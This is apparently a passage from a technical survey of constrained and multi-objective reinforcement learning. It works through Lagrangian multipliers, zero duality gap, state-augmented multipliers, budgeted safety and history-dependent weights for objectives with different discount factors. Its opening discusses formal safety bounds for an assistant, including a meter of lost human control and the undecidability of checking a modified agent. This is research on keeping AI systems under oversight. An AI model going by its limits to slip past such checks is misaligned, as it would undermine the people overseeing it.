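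If the condition holds and there are no errors, the assistant never violates the safety requirements. With errors, the bound on the probability of failure contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. The terms grow because discounting makes the penalty for a late violation very small when the assistant plans at the start. For example, with γ = 0.05, ten rounds, and every impact violation at the full size of 1, weights of 50, 26, 25, 20 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, the combined error must be below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

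The theorem contains two further guarantees. The first concerns a meter that runs from 0 to 1 and tracks how far people have lost control. If no safety violation occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level L during T rounds is at most e^(−L²/(2T)). For ten rounds and a level of one half, this limit is 98.8%, so it rules out very little. The second guarantee, that people benefit overall, requires the expected task utility in every safe situation to reach B, its maximum. Even then, the permitted error is zero.

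All of this assumes that the utilities remain unchanged. If an attacker can modify the assistant, someone has to check the modified version, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide for every agent and environment whether a violation will ever occur. Nayebi proposes checking only a limited number of steps, by running the agent many times and estimating how often it violates the requirements. In the proof for this proposal, an agent passes if the estimate is below one quarter, so an agent that violates the requirements in one run out of ten would usually pass.

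## Setting minimum levels and letting the weights adjust to meet them

Many owners want as much speed as possible, provided that safety reaches an acceptable level, which is less extreme than strict priority. They can often name that level more easily than a weight. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets the minimum levels and the algorithm works out the weights.

Let J0 be the return of the main objective, and let c1, c2 and so on be the minimum levels for the others. The agent maximises J0 subject to J1 ≥ c1, J2 ≥ c2 and so on. The standard method replaces these constraints with extra terms in the score, which then becomes the *Lagrangian*:

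J0 + λ1 (J1 − c1) + λ2 (J2 − c2) + ...

The nonnegative numbers λ1, λ2, ... are the *Lagrange multipliers*. For any given multipliers, the minimum levels only add a constant to the score, so they do not affect which policy scores highest. The agent therefore maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the main objective and λi on objective i.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants as much speed as possible with an average safety return of at least −2.5. The Lagrangian is J1 + λ (J2 + 2.5), where J1 is speed and J2 is safety. If λ is below 0.52, dashing scores highest, but its safety return of −4.5 is below the minimum. If λ is a little above 0.52, creeping scores highest, and its safety return of −1.22 is better than the owner asked for. The best policy that meets the minimum dashes on 39% of runs and creeps on the others, for average returns of 7.96 in speed and −2.50 in safety. This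 policy maximizes the Lagrangian only when λ is about 0.52.

Switching from creeping to dashing gains 1.71 units of speed and loses 3.28 units of safety, so the multiplier is 1.71/3.28, or 0.52, a number the owner never chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint. A *primal-dual method* finds it by updating the policy and the multiplier in turn, raising the multiplier while the policy is below the floor and lowering it when the policy is above. According to the textbook, this process can oscillate. The policy violates the constraint if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if it reacts too strongly.

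### Zero duality gap

For any multipliers, the highest Lagrangian is at least as high as the best J0 among policies that meet the minimum levels, because every added term is zero or positive for those policies. Each choice of multipliers therefore gives an upper limit on this best J0. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these limits and the best J0. For the robot, the lowest limit is 7.96, which occurs at λ = 0.52, where dashing and creeping have the same Lagrangian. The best policy that meets the minimum level also has a speed of 7.96, so the gap is zero.

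*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero whenever the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every minimum level (Slater's condition). In the proof, averaging the visit counts of the best policies for two sets of minimum levels gives a policy that meets the average of those levels and earns the average of the two returns. The best achievable J0 is therefore a concave function of the minimum levels, and a standard optimisation theorem then implies that the gap is zero. With neural networks, the gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy.

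The result depends on allowing random policies. If the robot must always take the same action in a given state, the best it can do while meeting the floor is to creep, which gives a speed of 7.29 and a gap of 0.67. The gap can also be positive when the agent must meet its constraints under a range of possible transition probabilities, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a counterexample.

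Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and minimum levels trace the same Pareto front. This might seem to mean that a designer who knew the right multipliers could use them as fixed weights and drop the constraints.

### A monitoring task that fixed weights cannot solve

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show with a small example why this does not work. An agent moves between a hub and two sites. From the hub, it must go to one of the sites, and at a site, it can stay or return to the hub. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the hub.

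The returns here are long-run averages instead of discounted totals, so J0, J1 and J2 are the shares of time spent at the hub, site 1 and site 2. They add up to 1, so the best the agent can do is spend a third of its time in each place. It does this by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability at every step. No memoryless policy that fixes one action per place can achieve this, because the agent ends up either staying at one site forever or moving back and forth between the hub and one site.

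With the constraints moved into the score, the agent in effect earns 1 for each step at the hub, λ1 for each step at site 1 and λ2 for each step at site 2. The table lists the best policies for each combination of multipliers. It omits the cases where λ2 is larger than λ1, since they mirror the cases shown.

| Multipliers | Best policies | Time at hub | Time at site 1 | Time at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
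| Both below 1, λ1 larger | Shuttle between the hub and site 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both below 1, equal | Return to the hub after every step at a site | 1/2 | Any share of the other half | The rest |
| λ1 = 1, λ2 below 1 | Anything that avoids site 2 | At most 1/2 | The rest | 0 |
| λ1 above 1, λ2 lower | Stay at site 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both above 1, equal | Spend all but a negligible share of time at the sites | 0 | Any share | The rest |
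| Both equal to 1 | Any policy at all | At most 1/2 | Any share | The rest |

When both multipliers are below 1, the two sites share half the agent's time, so at least one of them gets a quarter or less. When the multipliers differ and the larger one is above 1, the agent never leaves the site with the larger multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not discuss equal multipliers above 1. With them, the agent could meet both minimums by splitting its time between the sites, but it would spend no time at the hub, and staying at one site forever would score just as well.

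The only remaining option is to set both multipliers to 1. Every step then earns the same reward wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal, including tossing a coin at each step and never visiting site 2.

The duality gap is nevertheless zero. If both multipliers equal λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is 1/2 − λ/6 for λ up to 1 and λ/3 above that. This maximum is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 1/3, the largest share of time the agent can spend at the hub while meeting the minimum levels. Because the gap is zero, the right multipliers give the correct value for J0, and every policy that solves the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at those multipliers, though other policies may maximize it too.

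Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this problem to be common. For any fixed weights, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal, but often only policies that choose actions at random can solve a constrained problem. In such cases, a policy that solves the constrained problem can only tie with one that doesn't, as on the flat stretches of the Pareto front described earlier.

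### Updating the multipliers while the agent acts

Their remedy is to keep changing the multipliers after training and to let the agent observe them.

1. During training, the designer draws states and multipliers at random and rewards the agent with r0 + λ1 (r1 − c1) + λ2 (r2 − c2) + ..., where r0, r1 and so on are the rewards for a single step. The agent observes the multipliers as part of its state, so any standard algorithm can learn one policy that covers all their values.
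2. When the agent starts work, every multiplier is 0.
3. The agent acts for an epoch of T0 steps without changing the multipliers.
4. At the end of the epoch, it replaces each λi with λi − η × (average reward on objective i during the epoch − ci), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η controls how fast the multipliers change.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for as long as it runs.

This is a form of state augmentation in which the multipliers serve as the agent's memory. As long as a multiplier does not hit zero, it is proportional to how far the agent has fallen behind on its objective. Multipliers cannot fall below zero, which limits how much credit the agent can build up by exceeding a minimum. The changing weights form a priority schedule that depends on the agent's history, as do the weights that the next section derives from discounting.

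Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the monitoring task with η = 0.5 and epochs of 10 steps, so each step the agent falls behind at a site adds 0.05 to that site's multiplier. At first the agent shuttles between the hub and whichever site is further behind. The sites together get half its time but need two thirds, so both multipliers drift upwards. When the agent is more than 20 steps behind at a site, that site's multiplier passes 1, and the agent spends the next epoch there. This lowers the site's multiplier by about 0.33 and raises the other by about 0.17. For the multipliers to stay in balance, the agent must shuttle in about two epochs out of three and stay at a site in the other. It therefore spends a third of its time at the hub.

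In a run of 1,000 epochs, the agent's share of time at site 1 averaged exactly one third. However, the agent never learned to choose at random. Its probability of staying at site 1 jumped between 0 and 1 as the multiplier crossed 1.

A primal-dual method that keeps training while it runs also meets the constraints on average, but it has to relearn its behaviour after each switch. In a comparison run of 400,000 epochs, the multiplier for site 1 passed 1 after about 382,000 epochs, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000, and the agent fell further behind while it lagged. The augmented policy avoids this delay because it has already learned what to do at every multiplier.

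### What the guarantee covers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if an agent always acts optimally for its current multipliers, its long-run average on every constrained objective reaches the minimum level with probability one. They also prove that the agent's expected long-run average on the main objective is at most ηB²/2 below the best achievable.

The theorem has three assumptions. Some policy must exceed every minimum level by a positive margin. The differences between the rewards and the minimum levels must be bounded, and B comes from this bound. The average reward in each epoch must be an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. This last assumption rarely holds exactly, because each epoch starts wherever the previous one ended. A second version of the theorem allows a small bias if the epochs are long enough, but the loss on the main objective is then slightly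 larger.

The theorem defines B as a bound on each constraint separately, but the proof requires B² to bound the sum of the squared differences over all constraints. In the monitoring task, this sum is largest at a site, where it is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. With η = 0.5, the possible loss is about 0.14, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent spends at least 19% of the time at the hub. Reducing η to 0.05 lowers the possible loss to 0.014, but the agent must fall 200 steps behind at a site before it stays there.

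The guarantee does not mean that the agent meets its minimum levels at any particular moment or by any deadline. For example, while the monitoring agent is at site 1, it neglects site 2. The guarantee also does not give the designer a finished policy to use alone. If the designer froze the multipliers, the monitoring agent would shuttle between the hub and one site forever, or never leave a site.

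Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method on a larger task, in which an agent moves around a 10 by 10 square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. They trained it for 1,000,000 iterations and then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers after every step. All 100 runs met all four requirements, most of them comfortably. The task was fairly easy, since the requirements took up only half the agent's time and there was no main objective to compete with them. However, the method worked even with epochs of one step, which are far shorter than the theorem requires.

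### Meeting a limit in every run

A constraint that holds on average over the long run can still fail on a single flight. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives aircraft landings as an example in which a constraint should hold every time. Instead of using a multiplier, it adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state. Each unsafe step uses up part of the budget, and once the budget is gone, every further step incurs a large penalty.

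For the delivery robot, a budget of 2.5 rules out dashing straight across the square, which uses 4.5, so the robot has to creep on every run. The owner loses 0.67 units of speed compared with a limit on the average. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solution approaches that of the strict problem as the penalty grows. A real program must use a finite penalty, so a large enough gain on the task could still outweigh it.

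### Finding a single policy

Other researchers have looked for one policy that meets the constraints on average without changing multipliers. The usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture policy that picks at random from all the policies produced during training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture takes a lot of memory and that the policy it picks may badly violate the constraints. In practice, people deploy the last policy from training, which these guarantees do not cover.

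Their method adds to the Lagrangian a quadratic penalty whose size depends on a number β. In the monitoring task, every policy ties with a Lagrangian of 1/3 when both multipliers are 1. Near the minimum levels, the penalty subtracts β/2 times the sum of the squared differences between the sites' shares of time and one third, so only policies that spend exactly a third of their time in each place score highest. Because the new score is not a weighted sum, it can select a policy that no fixed weights can.

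Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best return and of every minimum level, after a number of policy updates that grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error can take 64 times as many updates. The proof covers small environments and a simple class of policies. For neural networks, they have only experiments, in which the method performed about as well as established ones.

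### Replacing hand-set weights with constraints

Even where suitable fixed weights exist, they can be hard to find. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, studied buildings with solar panels and batteries. The buildings had to minimise their electricity costs, keep their average use of the grid below 27% of peak demand, and meet all their own demand in the long run. They trained agents with 414 pairs of fixed multipliers, and only 7 pairs met both the grid and demand requirements. Agents with state augmentation didn't need this search, because each building adjusted its own multipliers during operation and averaged its grid multiplier with its neighbours'.

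This exchange between neighbours was essential, because without it the buildings stayed within the grid limit by postponing demand indefinitely. The method scaled to 1,000 buildings when the exchange was included. Like the theorem it builds on, the method controls averages but allows temporary peaks.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning in general should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their tests, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the 6 largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, versus 74% with the closest fixed weight. They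 acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run.

They also argue that constraints improve accountability, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a requirement has changed from 70% to 60%. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold, and that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it in use.

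Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) dropped the main objective altogether in *Constraints as Rewards*. They taught a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up using only constraints, such as ending within 0.001 radians of the target joint angles and never swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. The robot succeeded, while none of five hand-designed reward functions got it to the target pose. They do not claim that every reward function would fail.

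Some of their constraints require an event, such as falling over, to have zero probability. No policy can do better than zero, so Slater's condition fails and the theorems above do not apply. The multiplier for falling can also never decrease, because the robot cannot exceed the requirement. One way to avoid both problems is to allow a small positive probability.

An adaptive multiplier does not always beat a well-chosen fixed one. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a multiplier that responds to costs during use with a fixed value selected on training tasks. The adaptive version earned 9% more reward in one environment and 4% more in another, but 5% less in a third. In the remaining two, the difference was about 1% or less.

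### Who sets the thresholds

Somebody still has to choose the minimum levels. Ishihara and colleagues picked 0.001 radians and 2 radians per second by hand, much as another designer would pick weights. Each level also implies a weight. If the delivery robot's owner raises the safety floor from −2.5 to −1, a unit of safety becomes worth 1.14 units of speed instead of 0.52. If the owner lowers it to −5, dashing meets the floor, so the multiplier falls to 0 and safety no longer counts. An owner who finds the implied weight absurd has reason to reconsider the floor.

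One advantage of thresholds is that people can understand them. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers simulated walking, notes that the designer must adapt the limits to each body model. A model with active trunk muscles, for example, needs a different limit on the torque in its lower back. But such a limit is a physical quantity that an expert can judge, unlike an abstract reward weight.

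Some thresholds come from outside the learning problem, such as the limit on average power in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the multiplier adjusts to the weight that each vehicle and task requires. Others can come from the agent's own performance. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) train agents to withstand tampering with their inputs. They show that existing methods amount to using a fixed multiplier, and they use an adaptive one instead. One of their constraints requires each new policy to do at least as well in the worst case as the one before. The designer then doesn't have to choose an absolute level, but the constraint doesn't establish whether the final level is good enough.

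A program can also learn the thresholds from examples. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with a safety rule whose numbers are unknown and a small set of labelled examples. Its method estimates the numbers while training the policy, and its agent performed almost as well as one given the true limits. Somebody still has to write the form of the rule and label the examples, but judging whether a run was safe may be easier than choosing the numbers.

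## Changing weights over time when objectives discount the future differently

In nearly all the examples so far, the objectives shared one discount factor, but often they should have different ones. A household robot may serve one person who cares mostly about this week and another who plans years ahead, and even a single person wants some things soon and others eventually. When discount factors differ, an agent that keeps the same weights can abandon its own plan at every step.

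### The procrastination example

Pitis shows this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, whose discount factor is 0.5 because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, whose discount factor is 0.9 because the benefits of work come later anyway. Both objectives have a weight of 1.

| Plan | Play return | Work return | Sum |
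|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent applies equal weights again the next day, it faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. This repeats every day, and the agent ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

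Using one discount factor for both objectives, as most reinforcement learning software does, doesn't solve the problem. With equal weights, a day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, so the agent still plays forever, whatever the common factor is. If the designer raises the weight on work enough, the agent works forever and gets 3.00. No fixed weights make it play exactly once, because it is always in the same state and would have to remember whether it had already played.

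### Why no fixed weights can work

Pitis's impossibility theorem generalises the example. It states that no combined preference can meet all of these conditions:

- it obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, as each objective does separately;
- it satisfies Pareto indifference;
- it exists for every possible set of objectives, including conflicting ones with different discount factors;
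- every objective can affect it, so no weight is zero.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof combines two earlier theorems. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, with the same weights today and tomorrow. Pitis's theorem implies that any preference that obeys the first condition has a value equal to today's reward plus a discount factor times tomorrow's value. The combined preference must therefore have its own discount factor, γ.

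The procrastination example shows why no γ works. Suppose the agent plays today and has two possible plans for tomorrow onwards. The first is to play once and then work, with returns of 0.5 for play and 2.7 for work. The second is a coin toss between playing forever and working forever, with average returns of 0.5 for play and 1.5 for work. The play returns are equal, so the plans differ only in their work returns, by 1.2. Discounted to today, this difference is 0.9 × 1.2, so γ must be 0.9.

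Suppose a gamble with a 10% chance of playing forever and a 90% chance of working forever replaces the coin toss. Its average returns are 0.1 for play and 2.7 for work. The two plans now have equal work returns and differ only by 0.4 in play. Seen from today, this difference shrinks to 0.5 × 0.4, so γ must be 0.5, which contradicts the value required by the coin toss.

The general proof finds two such comparisons for any pair of conflicting objectives, so γ would have to equal both objectives' discount factors. If all objectives have the same discount factor, γ can take that value without contradiction, and fixed weights are safe. The theorem also allows discount factors to vary with the state and action, in which case the objectives' factors must match at every state and action.

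### A schedule that restores consistency

The proof uses the same weights today and tomorrow. If tomorrow's weights may depend on what has happened, both comparisons can come out right. Let wi be today's weight on objective i, γi its discount factor and wi′ tomorrow's weight. A difference of one unit in tomorrow's value of objective i is worth wi γi from today's point of view. In tomorrow's combined value it is worth wi′, which is worth γ wi′ today. Dynamic consistency requires these to match:

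γ wi′ = wi γi

An objective's weight tomorrow is therefore its weight today multiplied by its own discount factor, up to a scale shared by all objectives. Pitis proves that weights that change this way satisfy all the conditions, provided the combined preference is allowed to depend on history.

In the example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. These values are the original 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.50 the agent has already received. Working is still worth more, so the agent starts work as planned.

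The agent also keeps working. If it postpones work by a day, it loses 0.3 on the work objective and gains 0.5 on play, so it plays only if the weight on play is more than 0.6 times the weight on work. The ratio of the play weight to the work weight is 1 on the first day, 0.56 on the second and 0.31 on the third.

How much the schedule matters in practice depends on the discount factors and the length of the run. With factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the ratio of the weights changes by about 4% per step. It changes by less than a fifth over five steps, so fixed weights may work well enough, but by a factor of more than 60 over 100 steps.

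### What the agent has to store

Because the weights depend on the past, the agent must augment its state with information about the past. Storing the whole history would be impractical, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis shows that one number per objective is enough. The number starts at 1, and at each step the agent multiplies it by γi/γ. The current weight is the stored number times the initial weight, so the same stored numbers work for any initial weights. If the discount factors are constant, the agent can store a step counter instead.

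The theorem does not determine γ, the combined discount factor. Pitis mentions setting it to the highest individual factor, or choosing it so that the weights always add to 1. In the example, the first option gives second-day weights of 0.56 and 1, and the second gives 0.36 and 0.64. Both lead to the same choices, because only the ratio of the weights matters from any one history. γ matters when comparing situations with different histories, and Pitis regards the choice of γ as an ethical question that should not be settled by whatever seems to work.

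### What economists had found

Economists met the same problem when they tried to combine the preferences of patient and impatient people. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They can each get 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. With equal weights, the first option has a total value of 20 and the second 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are one day further ahead, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When that day comes, the totals are again 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10 instead.

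Jackson and Yariv prove that every fixed weighted sum has this *present bias* if at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors and all members have the same utility within each period. The group's effective discount factor rises with delay because the impatient members account for less of the total weight on later periods.

Agreeing on an average discount factor does not avoid this, as Jackson and Yariv show with two people whose discount factors are 0 and 1. Suppose consumption starts out equal across three periods, and a change adds 1 unit in the first period, removes 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. The first person cares only about the first period and gains 1. The second person counts all periods equally and also gains 1. But at the average discount factor of 0.5, the change is worth 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the group rejects a change that both members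 want.

By their general theorem, if a group's preference respects unanimous agreement and is time consistent, its discount factor must be that of one member. If all members have different discount factors, that member is a dictator. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, proved a related result for settings where each person can have separate consumption. If the group's preference respects unanimity, ignores the past and is time consistent, it must be a linear combination of the individual utilities. For it to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Pitis's theorem extends this line of work from consumption streams to agents acting in an environment with states.

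The theorem of Jackson and Yariv seems to rule out the schedule derived above, which is time consistent and has no dictator. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, resolve the conflict by separating three properties:

- *Stationarity*: the preference between two plans stays the same if both start a day later, judged from the same day.
- *Time invariance*: the group ranks future plans in the same way on every day.
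- *Time consistency*: the economists' name for dynamic consistency.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency in effect requires both stationarity and time invariance. A group whose members have different discount factors cannot be stationary, but it can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. Millner and Heal show that it must then change its weights in proportion to γi^t after t periods, the same schedule Pitis later derived for artificial agents. For Constantine and Patience, the weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.8. Taking 10 units immediately is then worth 13 and waiting for 15 is worth 13.35, so they wait as planned.

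The experimental evidence is open to the same objection. Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose rewards for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by the study's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, the planners made one-off choices and could not revise a plan later. The results are strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence on whether people would break their plans. Millner and Heal also reinterpret household spending data that Adams and colleagues published in 2014, and find that weights that change over time often fit it well.

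### Computing the best policy

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how to plan for several people with different discount factors. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it once, in which case each loses 1 million that year and earns 6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

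| Years of waiting before expanding | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. An agent that reset the weights to equal every year would always plan to expand in two years and never do it. Under the consistent schedule, Alice's weight doubles relative to Bob's each year. If they expand now instead of next year, Alice gains 0.67 and Bob loses 1.67, so expanding now raises the weighted sum once her weight is more than 2.5 times his, which happens after two years.

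An agent without memory could instead expand with a probability of one quarter each year. Its expected sum would be 13.67, which is better than expanding at once or never but worse than waiting exactly two years. Memoryless policies are also harder to find. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with two people who receive identical rewards. An agent that counts steps doesn't need to randomise to do as well as any other agent, and an algorithm finds its best policy in polynomial time if no two discount factors are too close together.

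*Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994) showed that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a certain time, so the counter eventually becomes unnecessary. Bahmani and colleagues compute this final policy by giving people strict priority in order of patience. They optimise for the most patient person first, then use the next most patient to choose among the remaining policies, and so on. The ratio between a patient person's weight and a less patient person's weight grows without limit, so in a finite task it eventually exceeds any weight gap. A designer who starts with equal weights and different discount factors has therefore chosen a lexicographic order for the distant future, perhaps without noticing.

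Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, tested a similar schedule in video games. Their agents had a single reward but discounted it hyperbolically, so the penalty for one more step of delay shrinks as the delay grows. They approximated this with a weighted sum of ordinary discount factors. One agent changed the weights in proportion to γi^t, and another reused the original weights at every step. The first agent, which was time-consistent, did better in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It still did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that could also observe the time, so knowing the time does not explain the whole gain. Each result is based on three training runs per game, and the experiment does not cover objectives with separate rewards.

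### Whose preferences the schedule follows

The schedule is consistent because it always follows the preferences of the first moment. Millner and Heal prove that it is equivalent to keeping the initial weights permanently and applying them to each person's total utility since the start. The starting date therefore affects every later decision.

In the procrastination example, the weight on play falls to 0.28% of the weight on work after ten days. Suppose the agent then has a one-time choice between a day's work worth 0.3 and a treat worth 50 on the play objective, a hundred times the usual amount. Under the schedule, the treat is worth only 0.14 in units of work, so the agent declines it. Anyone applying the original equal weights that day would accept it.

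Whether this is acceptable depends on whom it affects. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who reset the weights to equal ten years later would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that transfer unfair, and the consistent schedule avoids it. The twins are present throughout, and the inheritance provides a natural starting date.

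Their second example is a country that discovers enough oil to provide income for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract, and later generations had no part in the first decision. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own weights afresh, though they do not claim that it should. Pitis's objection to relying on dynamic consistency over long horizons applies to cases like this.

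Giving every future generation its own positive weight does not remove the problem. Pitis notes that if there are infinitely many generations and their utilities are bounded, a finite number of early generations still decides the outcome. Another option is to ignore time and choose the memoryless policy with the best average result across all days, which in the procrastination example means working forever. But playing on the first day would make that day's planner better off without hurting anyone later, so this policy violates the Pareto principle. Economists have shown more generally that no rule can always respect Pareto optimality and also treat all generations equally.

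An agent could also accept that its preferences will change and choose a plan that none of its later selves will want to break. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) takes this approach for groups that must decide when to stop. If each day's choice had to ignore the past, the procrastinator would still play every day under this approach, because with equal weights, playing today gains 0.5 and working gains 0.3 whatever the later selves do.

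### Two compromises

Pitis proposes two ways to limit the first moment's control while keeping most of the benefit of planning. Both rely on discounting, which means the distant future adds little to the value calculated at the first moment. If the procrastinator plays once and then works for 30 days, the value to the first day is already about 3.09, which is more than the value of working forever, whatever happens afterwards.

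Under *N-step commitment*, the agent follows the schedule for N steps and then resets the weights to their initial values. With N = 30, the procrastinator plays one day in every 30, which is worth 3.19 when valued from the first day. The drawback is that each reset abruptly discards all the agent's earlier plans.

*Historical discounting* replaces the reset with a gradual change. At every step, the agent computes

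new weight = η × (old weight × γi/γ) + (1 − η) × the weight people would now choose afresh

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the first moment keeps control for ever. At η = 0, the agent applies fresh weights at every step. In between, old preferences fade but never disappear completely.

Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, an objective for occasional play gradually replaces the original play objective. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play only if there was none in the previous nine steps. The last column shows the value of each result under the first day's preferences.

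| η | What the agent does | Value to the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
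| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the first day loses only 3% of the value it would get with full control, and the agent adopts the new preference for occasional play after 15 steps. The table measures only the first day's losses, so it isn't enough to judge whether this is a good compromise. It leaves out how much the people at step 12, who already want occasional play, lose by waiting.

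Historical discounting also depends on γ, which the possibility theorem leaves open. The formula adds old weights to fresh ones, so their relative size now matters. In the original example, where preferences do not change, an agent with η = 0.65 and γ = 0.9 plays for three days and then works forever. If γ is 1 instead, the weight on play never falls below 0.6 times the weight on work, and the agent plays forever. A designer who uses this method therefore has to justify η and γ as well as the initial weights.

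Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest judging an agent by how each person has fared at regular checkpoints. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had a preferred type of restaurant so far, and its final score is the product of all these counts. If one friend never had a preferred type in the first ten dinners, the final score would be zero, even if the assistant made up for this later. The method doesn't privilege the first moment's preferences, but somebody has to choose the interval between checkpoints. Klassen and colleagues leave open which scoring rule and interval would be best.

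## Changing weights over time when the people served disagree about the facts

Disagreement about the facts, like a difference in discount factors, is a reason to change an agent's weights while it acts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, but two companies sharing a security system may expect different attacks, and family members sharing a household robot may disagree about what its actions will do.

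Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that acts for two or more people or groups, called principals. Each principal has a utility function and a set of beliefs about how the world works and what the agent will observe. The principals agree on a policy before the agent starts, and each judges it by the utility they expect under their own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy that is Pareto optimal by these judgements must give more and more weight to whichever principal predicts the agent's observations better.

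### Dividing a cake of unknown colour

In the standard example, which comes from the same work, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about the cake's colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks. The robot sees the cake before dividing it.

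If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

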